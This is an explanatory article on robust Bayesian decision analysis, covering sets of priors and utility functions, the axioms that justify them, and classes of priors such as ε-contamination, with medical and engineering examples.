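# Robust Bayesian decision analysis: bounding priors and utility functions when knowledge and values are both incomplete

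## From one prior and one utility function to sets of both

Robust Bayesian decision analysis is a method for comparing options when the decision maker cannot put exact figures on the probabilities, the values at stake, or both. It is a branch of robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, describes as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. A standard Bayesian decision analysis uses one probability distribution and one utility function to give each option a single score. The robust version uses a set of distributions and a set of utility functions, which give each option a range of scores.

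### The standard analysis

A decision problem of this kind has options, states and outcomes. The options are what the decision maker can do, and the states are the ways the world might be. Exactly one state is true, but the decision maker does not know which. Each option leads to one outcome in each state. For example, a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease has two options (treat or not) and two states (disease or no disease). This gives four outcomes, the worst of which is leaving a sick patient untreated.

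The prior is a probability distribution over the states that expresses what the decision maker believes before seeing the data. The likelihood connects the data to the states: for each state, it is the probability of getting the data that did in fact turn up. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution the decision maker should hold once the data are in:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / Σ p(x | θ′) p(θ′)

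Here θ is a state, x is the data, and the sum runs over all the states. Suppose the doctor gives the disease a prior probability of 0.5 and orders a test that comes back negative for 30% of people who have the disease and 90% of people who do not. If the result is negative, the posterior probability of disease is (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 0.25.

Utility measures how much the decision maker values an outcome, and choices between gambles give the numbers their meaning. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, an outcome has utility 0.7 when the decision maker would as soon have it for certain as take a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. The posterior expected utility of an option d is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the posterior:

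EU(d) = Σ p(θ | x) u(d, θ)

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest posterior expected utility. Suppose the utility is 1 for a healthy patient left untreated and 0 for a sick patient left untreated. Treatment cures the disease but has side effects, and the patient values it at 0.7 whether or not the disease is present. If the posterior probability of disease is 0.25, not treating has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, against 0.7 for treating. The doctor should therefore leave the patient untreated, by a small margin.

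The 0 and the 1 in this example are a convention, like the 0 and 100 degrees assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. If the doctor multiplies every utility by a positive number a and adds a constant b, each expected utility EU becomes a × EU + b, and the order of the options stays the same. Decision theorists therefore treat a utility function as fixed only up to scale and origin, or "up to a positive affine transformation", as Levi (1999) puts it in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*. The analyst may pick two outcomes, called the anchor outcomes, and set their utilities at 0 and 1.

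The anchors are a convenience with a single utility function but necessary with several. Suppose two doctors agree about everything, but one records utilities from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 100. If both functions are put into one set, the upper bound for not treating jumps from 0.75 to 75, even though the doctors don't disagree. Every utility function in the set must therefore give the same two outcomes the values 0 and 1, so the decision maker has to be sure which of the two is better.

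### When one prior or one utility function is too much to ask

A small change in the prior reverses the doctor's conclusion. If the prior is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the posterior probability of disease rises to one third, the value of not treating falls to 0.67, and treating becomes the better choice. Few doctors could justify choosing 0.5 over 0.6. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that if someone proposes a probability of 0.75 that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, there is no obvious reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.7497.

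How much this matters depends on the data. In *Robust Decision Analysis under Severe Uncertainty and Ambiguous Tradeoffs*, a study of how to respond to an invasive crayfish in Sweden, Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) point out that when data are sparse, the whole analysis depends on the prior. Suppose that in the medical example two specialists have priors of 0.25 and 0.75. After one negative test their posteriors are 0.1 and 0.5, and at a treatment value of 0.7 the first would not treat and the second would. After four negative tests, if the errors are independent, the posteriors are about 0.004 and 0.036, and the specialists agree not to treat. With only one test, the doctor could average the two priors and get back to 0.5, but the resulting recommendation would hide the experts' disagreement about what to do.

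Values can be just as hard to specify. People often have no settled view of an outcome they have never experienced. Sahlin, Persson and Vareman (2011), in *Unruhe und Ungewissheit*, discuss stem-cell research, where the long-term effects are uncertain and someone unacquainted with them cannot value them. In other cases the outcomes are familiar but the objectives conflict. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman mention interest groups that differ in how they weigh the cost of environmental management against ecological damage. A single person's objectives can conflict in the same way, and Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, in *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, draw examples from medicine and everyday life.

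People can usually offer only constraints, such as that one event is at least as likely as another, or that the value of an outcome lies within some range. Rios Insua (1990), in *On the Foundation of Decision Making under Partial Information*, starts from this observation and notes that it conflicts with the usual foundations of Bayesian decision making, which require precise inputs.

### Working with sets

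In the robust analysis, the decision maker keeps every prior they are unwilling to rule out. These priors form the set of priors, sometimes called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this set to a committee whose members each hold one of the distributions. The set of utilities contains every utility function compatible with the preferences the decision maker has been able to state. Levi pairs each admitted probability distribution with each admitted utility function. Under any one probability-utility pair, every option has a single expected utility, as in the standard analysis. When data arrive, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. An option's lower and upper expected utilities are its smallest and largest posterior expected utilities across all the pairs.

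Suppose the doctor accepts both specialists' priors and everything between them, so that after one negative test the probability of disease, p, lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The patient is also less sure than before. He prefers the treatment to a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome, and prefers a gamble with an 80% chance to the treatment, but he cannot say which he prefers when the chance is in between. The value of treating, w, so lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Not treating is worth 1 if the disease is absent and 0 if it is present, so its expected utility is 1 − p, which runs from 0.5 to 0.9. Treating is worth w in either state, so its expected utility runs from 0.6 to 0.8.

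Not treating is better exactly when 1 − p is greater than w. At p = 0.1 that holds for every value of w the patient admits, and at p = 0.5 it holds for none. The better option therefore depends on which admitted prior and utility function are used, a situation called indeterminacy.

The doctor can still use the analysis to rule out options. Suppose there is a third option, a long course of invasive investigations, worth 0.45 whether or not the disease is present. Treating is worth at least 0.6 under every pair, so the doctor can reject the third option without knowing p or w more precisely.

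Indeterminacy differs from a tie. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes indifference, where someone has judged two things equally good, from indecision, where they have made no such judgement. Suppose a new formulation with milder side effects adds 0.05 to the value of treating. The interval for treating becomes 0.65 to 0.85, which still lies inside the interval for not treating, so the two options remain unranked. If the doctor had judged them exactly equal, the same improvement would have made treating the better option.

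The analysis also needs to vary the prior and the utility function together. Suppose the doctor narrows p to between 0.1 and 0.25, with a best guess of 0.15, and the patient's best guess for w is 0.7. Not treating has the higher expected utility if the doctor holds w at 0.7 and moves p across its range, or holds p at 0.15 and moves w from 0.6 to 0.8. But at p = 0.25 and w = 0.8, treating is better, with an expected utility of 0.8 against 0.75. In *Joint Sensitivity in Bayesian Decision Theory*, Ruggeri (2003) remarks that research on Bayesian robustness has concentrated mainly on the prior, even though joint changes in the prior and the utility may be very influential.

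The method also works with more than two states. Rios Insua gives the example of a broker choosing one of six investments, whose payoffs depend on whether next year's market activity is very low, low, medium or high. The broker can say that a very low or low market is at least as likely as a medium or high one, and can give a probability range for each level, such as 0.2 to 0.5 for very low. The best payoff has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and the five in between have ranges. Four of the six investments survive because each is best under at least one admitted pair of prior and utility function. This is a modest reduction for a fair amount of questioning, but the broker did not have to make up exact values.

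### Four types of situation

Sahlin and colleagues use the four types of decision problem from the 2011 chapter on stem cells. The types differ in whether knowledge is good enough for precise probabilities and whether the decision maker's values are clear. The medical example can take all four forms, with 0.25 and 0.7 as the precise figures.

| Type | Knowledge | Values | Not treating | Treating |
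|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | clear | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 2 | unclear | clear | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | clear | unclear | 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 4 | unclear | unclear | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

Type 1 is the only case with a single best option, and the only one where the standard analysis is enough. In Type 2 the choice depends on whether p is below 0.3, which another test may well settle. In Type 3 it depends on whether w is below 0.75, and the doctor has to talk to the patient to find out because no test for the disease can reveal it. In Type 4 more data can sometimes settle the choice even though both p and w are uncertain. Once p falls below 0.2 or rises above 0.4, the same option is best for every w between 0.6 and 0.8, so the patient's uncertainty no longer matters.

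Sahlin and colleagues think Type 4 situations are not that uncommon. One of their examples is the rapid response to an invasive species that lives on trees. Managers may have to destroy every possible host near a sighting, even though they want to protect the trees and may not be sure that the threat is real. An attraction of the robust method is that it handles all four types the same way. The standard analysis is the special case in which the set of priors and the set of utility functions each have one member, and an analyst can widen either set without changing anything else.

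### The order of the work

An analysis goes through these steps, though in practice analysts often return to an earlier one:

1. List the options, the states and the outcomes.
2. Choose a likelihood for the data and set bounds on the prior.
3. Fix the anchor outcomes and set bounds on the utility function.
4. Update every prior in the set by Bayes' rule.
5. Compute the lower and upper posterior expected utility of each option.
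6. Drop the options that the bounds rule out.
7. If several options remain, collect more information and repeat the analysis, or choose among them on some further ground, such as the best worst case.

Much of the skill is in the second and third steps. Sets that are too narrow bring back the false precision the method is supposed to remove, but if they are too wide, the analysis can't rule out any option.

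### Origins

Doubts about precise probabilities predate robust Bayesian analysis. The historical supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article begins with John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. I. J. Good discussed how probability theory relates to rational behaviour in *Rational Decisions* (1952), and later wrote that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. Many readers have taken him to mean that a precise number exists in the mind but introspection cannot reach it. Isaac Levi, who published *On Indeterminate Probabilities* in 1974, held that a person may see clearly that the evidence supports no single number. He also let utilities vary, and Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, explains how the sets of probabilities and utilities can represent a group whose members differ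 in both beliefs and values. Among statisticians, James Berger set out "the robust Bayesian viewpoint" in 1984. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's later summary that a good answer is close to the Bayesian answer for any reasonable prior and sampling model. In 1990, Rios Insua supplied axioms that lead to families of probabilities and utilities together. The approach has since spread to economics, where *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (2021) reviews it both as sensitivity analysis and as a way to make decisions under ambiguity. Statisticians are still working on how to choose the set itself, which *On a Decision Analysis Framework for Prior Robustness* (2026) treats as a decision problem.

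## What justifies using sets, and whether beliefs and values can be bounded separately

The standard analysis rests on theorems showing that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability distribution and, given the anchor outcomes, one utility function represent those preferences as comparisons of expected utility. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Robust Bayesian analysis drops completeness but keeps most of the other axioms. The remaining axioms lead to sets, but it is less clear that they lead to separate sets for beliefs and values, which analysts usually use.

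### The case against completeness

Doubts about completeness are as old as modern expected utility theory. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that the theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation. Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic treatment of the theory without completeness in 1962, thought that none of the axioms described people accurately, but found only completeness hard to accept as a norm.

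Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give a medical example in which one treatment is expected to add 20 years of life at 70% quality and another 15 years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 and 13.5, but a patient who has not accepted that formula may have no preference to report.

There is also a more principled case for dropping the axiom. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats incomplete preferences as the ones a person could prove to others, starting from objective facts and using axioms such as transitivity as rules of inference. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Dealing with Uncertainty in Quantum Mechanics*, De Vos, de Cooman and colleagues (2025) compare a precise probability to a logical theory that settles every question, and they see no more reason to insist on precise probabilities than to accept only such theories.

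Cettolin and Riedl also report some evidence from people's choices that incomplete preferences exist. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, they designed tasks in which certain patterns of choice fit a person with several priors but don't fit models that assume completeness.

### From the remaining axioms to a set

Most of the theorems use a setting that Anscombe and Aumann introduced in 1963, in which an option gives a lottery with known chances in each state. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, give the example of an option that pays $10 or $20 with equal chances if the Republicans win the next presidential election. If they lose, it gives a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $10. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, starts from these axioms:

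- Preferences are transitive, and every option is at least as good as itself.
- X is at least as good as Y exactly when a mixture of X with a third option is at least as good as the same mixture of Y with that option (independence).
- If a ranking holds all along two converging sequences of options, it also holds between their limits (continuity).
- There is a best outcome and a worst outcome, and the best is strictly better.

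A geometric argument leads from these axioms to a set. Each option can be written as a list of numbers, the chance of each outcome in each state. Independence implies that the comparison between X and Y depends only on the direction of the difference between their lists, X minus Y. A difference is favourable if X is at least as good as Y. The sum of two favourable differences is also favourable, so the favourable differences form a convex cone, a region that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. Any closed convex cone is the region where every function in some collection of linear functions is at least zero. Each function here is an expected utility, so X is at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the collection gives X at least as high a value. If preferences are complete, the cone fills half the space and only one function remains.

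These functions are more general than probability-utility pairs. Each one assigns a number v(s, c) to receiving outcome c in state s, combining the probability of the state with the value of the outcome in that state. This value may vary with the state (state-dependent utility), as the value of an umbrella varies with the weather. The function is a probability-utility pair only if v(s, c) = p(s) u(c), so that each outcome has the same utility in every state.

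### When only beliefs or only values are imprecise

The simplest representation with a set joins several priors to one utility function. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, attribute it to the economist Truman Bewley. Option f is at least as good as option g when

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(g(s)) for every p in the set of priors.

Nakamura and Yanagita contrast this with a rule from Lehrer and Teper, under which f is at least as good as g overall if it is at least as good under at least one prior. This rule restores completeness but breaks transitivity. In the medical example, suppose not treating is worth between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the prior, while treating is worth 0.7 and an improved treatment is worth 0.75. Treating is at least as good as not treating under some prior, and not treating is at least as good as the improved treatment under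 some prior. By transitivity, the ordinary treatment would be at least as good as the improved one, but it is worse under every prior. Nakamura and Yanagita also study rules that combine the two approaches, using several sets of priors instead of one.

Rios Insua derives a set of priors from judgements of likelihood alone, for problems with finitely many states. His main condition concerns two collections of bets that pay the same total as each other in every state, with each bet in one collection matched to a bet in the other. If every bet but one in the first collection is at most as likely to pay as its match, the remaining bet must be at least as likely to pay as its match. For example, if a patient has exactly one of flu, a cold or an allergy, and flu is at most as likely as a cold, then "flu or an allergy" must be at most as likely as "a cold or an allergy". When the judgements satisfy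 this condition and some minor ones, there is a family of priors such that one event is judged at most as likely as another exactly when no prior in the family gives it a higher probability. With a further condition on conditional judgements, Bayes' rule applies to each prior that gives the observed event a positive probability.

The opposite case has one prior and a set of utilities. Some early results, including Aumann's, provided only a single utility function consistent with every stated preference. Such a function also ranks options that the person has left unranked, so it can't show where preferences are missing. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every utility function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Their theorem applies when the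 prizes form a compact metric space, which covers any finite list of outcomes and any closed, bounded range of money. The set is also essentially unique. Rios Insua gives a version for finitely many outcomes.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) treats both cases in the Anscombe and Aumann setting. It gives axioms for a model with one prior and a set of utilities. It also shows that preferences satisfy independence, continuity and a partial form of completeness exactly when they fit either this model or Bewley's, which has one utility and a set of priors. Such preferences can therefore be imprecise about beliefs or about values, but not both.

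### Two separate sets

When beliefs and values are both imprecise, the obvious approach is to keep a set for each and pair every prior with every utility function. Rios Insua does this, deriving the set of priors from judgements of likelihood and the set of utilities from preferences among lotteries with known chances. He then defines one option as at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair. His axioms do not imply this definition, because they govern beliefs and values separately and place no condition on the person's direct preferences among the options. Nau concluded in 2006 that separate sets lack "a compelling axiomatic basis".

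*Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) later gave two axiomatisations of preferences that are incomplete in both beliefs and tastes. Karni and Vierø credit Galaabaatar and Karni with the version for free pairing, in which every prior is combined with every utility function.

Karni and Vierø also show that under this version an analyst can measure imprecision about beliefs without knowing the utilities. The person compares a bet on an event with a lottery that offers the same two prizes at a known chance r. Whatever the prizes, the values of r at which the person can't choose run from the lower to the upper probability of the event. For the doctor, they would run from 0.1 to 0.5. This method doesn't show whether high probabilities go with high utilities.

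### Sets of pairs and the dispute over convexity

Seidenfeld and colleagues start from a case in which that connection matters. Two people have different probabilities and different utilities, but they agree that one prize is better than another. The only probability-utility pairs that respect every strict preference they share are their own two, so no compromise pair respects them all.

For example, suppose there are two states and three outcomes, and the worst, middle and best outcomes have utilities 0, u and 1. State 1 has probability p. The first person has p = 0.1 and u = 0.1, and the second has p = 0.3 and u = 0.4. The natural compromise is to average their values, which gives p = 0.2 and u = 0.25. Two options depend on the toss of a fair coin. With option X, heads gives the middle outcome in state 1 and the worst in state 2, and tails gives a 5% chance of the best outcome and otherwise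 the worst. With option Y, heads gives a 55% chance of the best outcome in state 1, and every other case gives the worst. The expected utility of X is (pu + 0.05)/2, and that of Y is 0.55p/2.

| Pair | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First person (0.1, 0.1) | 0.030 | 0.0275 |
| Second person (0.3, 0.4) | 0.085 | 0.0825 |
| Compromise (0.2, 0.25) | 0.050 | 0.055 |

Both people prefer X, but Y has the higher expected utility under the compromise pair. This happens because expected utility multiplies p by u, and the product of two averages differs from the average of two products. Averaging the two people's expected utilities preserves every preference they share, but the result can no longer be written as a single p and a single u, because the middle outcome then has a utility of 0.325 in state 1 and about 0.23 in state 2.

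A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Levi required convexity, arguing that someone torn between two distributions should also consider their averages as possible ways to resolve the conflict. With one fixed utility function, adding these averages does not affect comparisons of two options, because the expected utility under an average of two priors is the average of the two expected utilities. An option that is better under both priors is therefore also better under their average. The same holds for averages of utility functions under one fixed prior. The theorem by Seidenfeld and colleagues shows that the argument does not extend to pairs of a prior and a utility function.

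Convexity can cause problems even for priors alone. Suppose an engineer is sure that two components fail independently, and admits one prior in which each fails with probability 0.1 and another in which each fails with probability 0.5. The probability that both fail is 0.01 under the first prior and 0.25 under the second. The average of the two priors, which a convex set must contain, gives each component a failure probability of 0.3 but gives joint failure a probability of 0.13, where independence would require 0.09. The failures are therefore dependent under the average, which the engineer has ruled out.

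Adding averages can also matter when there are more than two options. Suppose the doctor admits only 0.1 and 0.5 as probabilities of disease, treating is worth 0.7, and a half dose is worth 0.91 without the disease and 0.41 with it. Not treating is best at 0.1 and full treatment is best at 0.5, but at 0.3 the half dose is best, with 0.76 against 0.7 for each of the others. E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is best under some admitted pair, so whether the half dose passes depends on whether the doctor admits the probabilities in between. The doctor should admit them if they are believable in their own right, as they usually are for a single event. Convexity is a convenience here, and an analyst shouldn't impose it on a set of pairs or on priors that must respect independence.

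### Why ordinary state-independence is too weak

Anscombe and Aumann obtain a probability-utility pair by adding an axiom of state-independence. If a person prefers one fixed lottery to another given some event of positive probability, the same preference must hold given any other event. This is enough when preferences are complete, because the person can compare the middle outcome with any known gamble in state 1, and the axiom requires the same comparison to hold in the other states. The middle outcome must therefore have the same utility in every state. Without completeness, there may be few such comparisons to which the axiom can apply.

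Nau proves that the axiom then guarantees much less. At least one function in the representing set is a probability-utility pair, and such pairs determine the bounds on any lottery that is the same in every state. For options that vary with the state, the bounds can extend beyond the values that any such pair gives.

His example has three states and an option X that gives the worst outcome in state 1, the middle one in state 2 and the best in state 3. The person judges that each state has a probability of at least 0.1 and that X is worth at least 0.5. The person also makes two more complicated comparisons, in which a coin flip combines X with prizes that depend on the state. For a probability-utility pair, these amount to

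p₁ (0.9 − u) ≤ EU(X) − 0.5

p₂ (u − 0.1) ≤ EU(X) − 0.5

The two brackets add up to 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more. Since p₁ and p₂ are both at least 0.1, X must be worth at least 0.54. Nau computes the exact minimum as 0.564, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.41, 0.10 and 0.49 and the middle outcome has a utility of about 0.743.

A state-dependent function can avoid this conclusion. If the probabilities stay the same but the middle outcome is worth 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, the left side of each inequality is zero and X is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.5. The ordinary axiom does not rule this function out, because the person has never compared the middle outcome with a known gamble in state 1 alone, only in a mixture with X. The lower bound therefore stays at 0.5, even though no pair consistent with the person's judgements gives a value close to it.

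Nau adds a stronger axiom that also covers these mixed comparisons. It carries a conditional preference from one event to another, after adjusting the preference's weight by the lower probability of the first event divided by the upper probability of the second. Applying it once raises the bound from 0.5 to 0.54, and further applications approach 0.564. Nau proves that preferences satisfy this axiom and the earlier ones exactly when they can be recovered from a set of pairs. Analysts can therefore collect every pair that satisfies the stated comparisons and take the bounds over those pairs, without applying the axiom step by step.

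Seidenfeld proposed another way to reach 0.564. If the person ranked a 54% chance of the best outcome at least as high as X, this would contradict the axioms, so Seidenfeld would infer that the person must prefer X. Nau objects that this inference assumes one of the two rankings must hold, but without completeness, neither has to. Someone may choose the 54% chance without ranking it at least as high as X. Nau is right that indirect reasoning is therefore an extra assumption, but the practical difference is small because both methods give the same bound.

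Strict preferences cause a further complication. Someone might hold all the preferences shared by the two people with pairs (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), and also consider the middle outcome strictly better than a 10% chance of the best outcome and strictly worse than a 40% chance. Each added preference excludes one of the pairs, and no other pair is available, so no pair represents all of these preferences. Seidenfeld and colleagues found that the preferences still satisfy their axioms. Their representation theorem therefore uses "almost state-independent" utilities, which vary only slightly between states, except in states of low total probability. In Nau's system, which uses weak preferences, the person would have to state a definite margin for each strict preference. Stating one margin leaves only one of the two pairs, and stating both makes the preferences incoherent.

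Even when every axiom holds, choices alone can't prove that the probabilities are the person's beliefs. Suppose someone acts as if two states were equally likely and the best outcome had the same value in both. The same choices would fit a probability of one third for state 1 if differences between outcomes mattered twice as much in state 1 as in state 2. Both interpretations lead to the same recommendation, but an analyst who reports the bounds as beliefs has to assume that the anchor outcomes have the same value in every state.

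### What free pairing costs

The two pairs from the earlier example also show what an analyst loses by separating beliefs from values. One option gives the middle outcome for certain and is worth u. A second is a bet that pays the best outcome in state 1 and the worst in state 2, and is worth p. A third gives the middle outcome in state 1 and the best in state 2, and is worth 1 − p + pu.

| Pair (p, u) | Middle outcome for certain | Bet on state 1 | Third option |
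|---|---|---|---|
| Held: (0.1, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Held: (0.3, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Added: (0.1, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Added: (0.3, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Under both of the (p, u) pairs that someone holds, (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), the middle outcome is at least as good as the bet. If the analyst records only that p is 0.1 or 0.3 and u is 0.1 or 0.4, the set also includes (0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.1). The bet is better under (0.3, 0.1), so the preference for the middle outcome no longer holds across the whole set. The advantage of the middle outcome then ranges from −0.2 to 0.3, instead of from 0 to 0.1.

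Pairing every prior with every utility function can remove preferences but cannot add any, because the larger set still contains the original pairs. An analyst who rejects options because another is better under every combination will therefore not wrongly reject any option by using separate sets, but may keep some that the original pairs would rule out.

Worst-case rules are less safe. Suppose the third option competes with a lottery that gives an 80% chance of the best outcome. The third option is worth 0.91 to one person and 0.82 to the other, so both prefer it. But with free pairing its lower bound falls to 0.73, so Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the highest lower bound, selects the lottery. That bound comes from a combination of beliefs and values that neither person holds.

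### Agreement for opposite reasons

The added pair may still belong in the set when the set represents a group. Both people prefer the middle outcome to the bet, but for different reasons. The first sees little difference between the two because both look poor. The second thinks state 1 is fairly likely but values the middle outcome more than the first does. If the group accepted the second person's probability and the first person's utility, it would prefer the bet. Economists call agreement in which differences in belief and value offset each other spurious unanimity. Seidenfeld and colleagues count all shared strict preferences as robust, whatever the reasons behind them, but someone who distrusts agreement that rests on opposite reasons has an argument for free pairing.

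The same problem arises in recent work on groups. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider people whose preferences are incomplete because their beliefs are imprecise. They start from a "dual" of the usual Pareto principle, under which society shouldn't consider one option at least as good as another if no individual does. They prove that in most cases this principle makes one person's tastes decide for everyone. They trace the result to spurious unanimity, which can arise even when all the individuals have the same set of priors. A weaker principle that ignores such agreements leads to rules under which society keeps every combination of the individuals' plausible priors. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) examines the dual principle for lotteries with known chances, where each person has a set of utilities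 instead of a set of priors.

The objection is weaker for a single decision maker. If one person has two coherent outlooks in mind, each with its own prior and utility function, a preference common to both is that person's own. The members of a group have to decide whether to act on agreements that would disappear if they compared their reasons.

### When separate bounds are acceptable

Separate bounds are reasonable when the judgements come from separate sources. In the medical example, the doctor gives a range for the probability of disease and the patient gives a range for the value of treatment. The patient's feelings about side effects have no bearing on which of the doctor's priors is right, so the analyst has no reason to exclude any combination of probability and value. In an earlier conference version of his paper, Nau describes separate sets as a special case that arises when people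 assess probabilities and utilities independently.

Separate bounds are also a good first pass in other problems. If one option is best under every combination of beliefs and values, the analyst can stop, because a smaller set of pairs would give the same answer. Otherwise, the analyst should find out which combinations prevent this and whether anyone holds them. This check matters most before applying a worst-case rule.

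The analyst should keep pairs together when each adviser or interest group brings both a prior and a utility function, unless the group has decided to discount agreements that rest on opposite reasons. The analyst also needs pairs to represent direct preferences between options, since these usually involve both beliefs and values. The analyst can still begin with separate ranges and add the preference as a joint constraint. Suppose p ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and u from 0.1 to 0.4. If the decision maker says that the middle outcome is at least as good as the bet on state 1, the analyst adds u ≥ p. This constraint rules out the pair p = 0.3 and u = 0.1 but keeps many others, so the decision maker doesn't have to choose between two complete outlooks.

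## Setting bounds on the prior

For a single event, a set of priors can be an interval, such as the doctor's range of 0.25 to 0.75 for the probability of disease. Many decisions depend instead on a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as the failure rate of a machine. A prior for such a quantity is a curve called a density, and the area under the curve between two values is the probability that the quantity lies between them. Nobody can inspect every possible curve, so the analyst states a rule for which ones to include. Statisticians call the priors that satisfy the rule a class.

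Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, lists four requirements that Berger set out in 1994 for a class of priors. It should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, big enough to reflect the uncertainty about the prior, and extensible to problems with several unknown quantities. No class does well on all four. Ruggeri, in *Bayesian Robustness*, complains that mathematical convenience has shaped many classes more than ease of elicitation has, and that bounds are often easy to compute for useless classes and hard for meaningful ones.

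### Parameter ranges in a standard family

The simplest approach is to choose a familiar family of distributions, such as the normal, and let its parameters vary:

Γ = {p(θ; ω) : ω ∈ Ω}

Here θ is the unknown quantity, ω stands for the prior's parameters, such as its mean and standard deviation, and Ω is the range of values they may take. The analyst asks the expert for a best guess, how far off it might be, and how confident the expert is in both figures.

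Picard and Vander Wiel (2017), in *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions*, work through an example from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers dropped a 2.5 kg anvil 25 times, from heights of 45 to 90 cm, on detonators of one type. They wanted to know whether a 5 cm drop had less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting one off. Before the tests, the scientist in charge estimated that half the detonators would go off at 70 cm, give or take a factor of 1.2. A standard analysis would express this estimate as a lognormal prior (a normal distribution for the logarithm of the height), with a 16% chance that the true height is below 58 cm and an 84% chance that it is below 84 cm.

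Picard and Vander Wiel instead accept any lognormal prior that puts the first probability between 0.05 and 0.25 and the second between 0.75 and 0.95. If the median stays at 70 cm, the factor of 1.2 can be replaced by any value from 1.12 to 1.31. If the factor is 1.17, the median can range from 64.9 to 75.5 cm. They also needed a prior for how quickly the chance of detonation rises with height. Experts find drop heights easier to think about than abstract parameters, so the scientist estimated the ratio of the height with a 50% chance of detonation to the height with a 10% chance.

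The single prior gave a posterior probability of 0.45 that the detonators met the requirement, and the set of priors gave a range of 0.30 to 0.65. These bounds allow only for uncertainty about the prior. When Picard and Vander Wiel used a different curve to relate height to the chance of detonation, the bounds became 0.01 to 0.07, although the two curves were practically the same over the heights tested.

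Parameter ranges are easy to explain and compute with, but every prior in the class has the same general shape, so the class may be too narrow. Ruggeri gives an example that goes back to Berger. An expert thinks θ is equally likely to be above or below 0, has a 50% chance of lying between −1 and 1, and has a symmetric density with one peak. A normal distribution fits this description, but so does a Cauchy distribution, which gives much more probability to values far from the centre. If a measurement with a standard error of 1 then comes out at 10, the posterior mean is 6.87 under the normal prior and 9.80 under the Cauchy.

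An analyst who kept the normal shape and moved only its centre, between −0.5 and 0.5, would get posterior means from 6.71 to 7.02 and wrongly conclude that the prior hardly matters. If the measurement had been 1, the two shapes would have given 0.69 and 0.52. Varying only the centre is therefore most misleading when the data are surprising.

### ε-contamination

The ε-contamination class starts from one elicited prior, π₀, and allows for a limited amount of error in it:

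Γ = {(1 − ε)π₀ + εq : q ∈ Q}

The distribution q is called the contamination, and Q contains all the contaminations the analyst allows. After eliciting π₀ in the usual way, the analyst asks how much of its probability might be misplaced. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst considers possible. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard analysis, and setting ε = 1 with no limits on q includes every prior in the class.

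The base prior and the contaminations can also come from two different models. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes an econometric method of this form, in which the base prior comes from a model with a single prior and the contaminations come from a weaker model with many priors. The weight on the weaker model is ε.

If q can be any distribution, the probability of an event E ranges from (1 − ε)π₀(E) to (1 − ε)π₀(E) + ε. For a doctor with a base prior of 0.5, ε = 0.1 gives a range of 0.45 to 0.55, and widening it to 0.25 to 0.75 requires ε = 0.5. The class is convenient because the analyst chooses only one number, ε, but it gives rare events oddly high upper probabilities. When ε = 0.1, an event with a base probability of 0.01 gets a range of 0.009 to 0.109, so its upper probability is almost eleven times the base value. Ruggeri compares this with a rule under which the error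 in any probability is at most a fraction ε of that probability or of its complement, whichever is smaller. The range is then 0.009 to 0.011. An expert who says the prior might be "10% wrong" could mean either, so the analyst has to ask which one the expert means.

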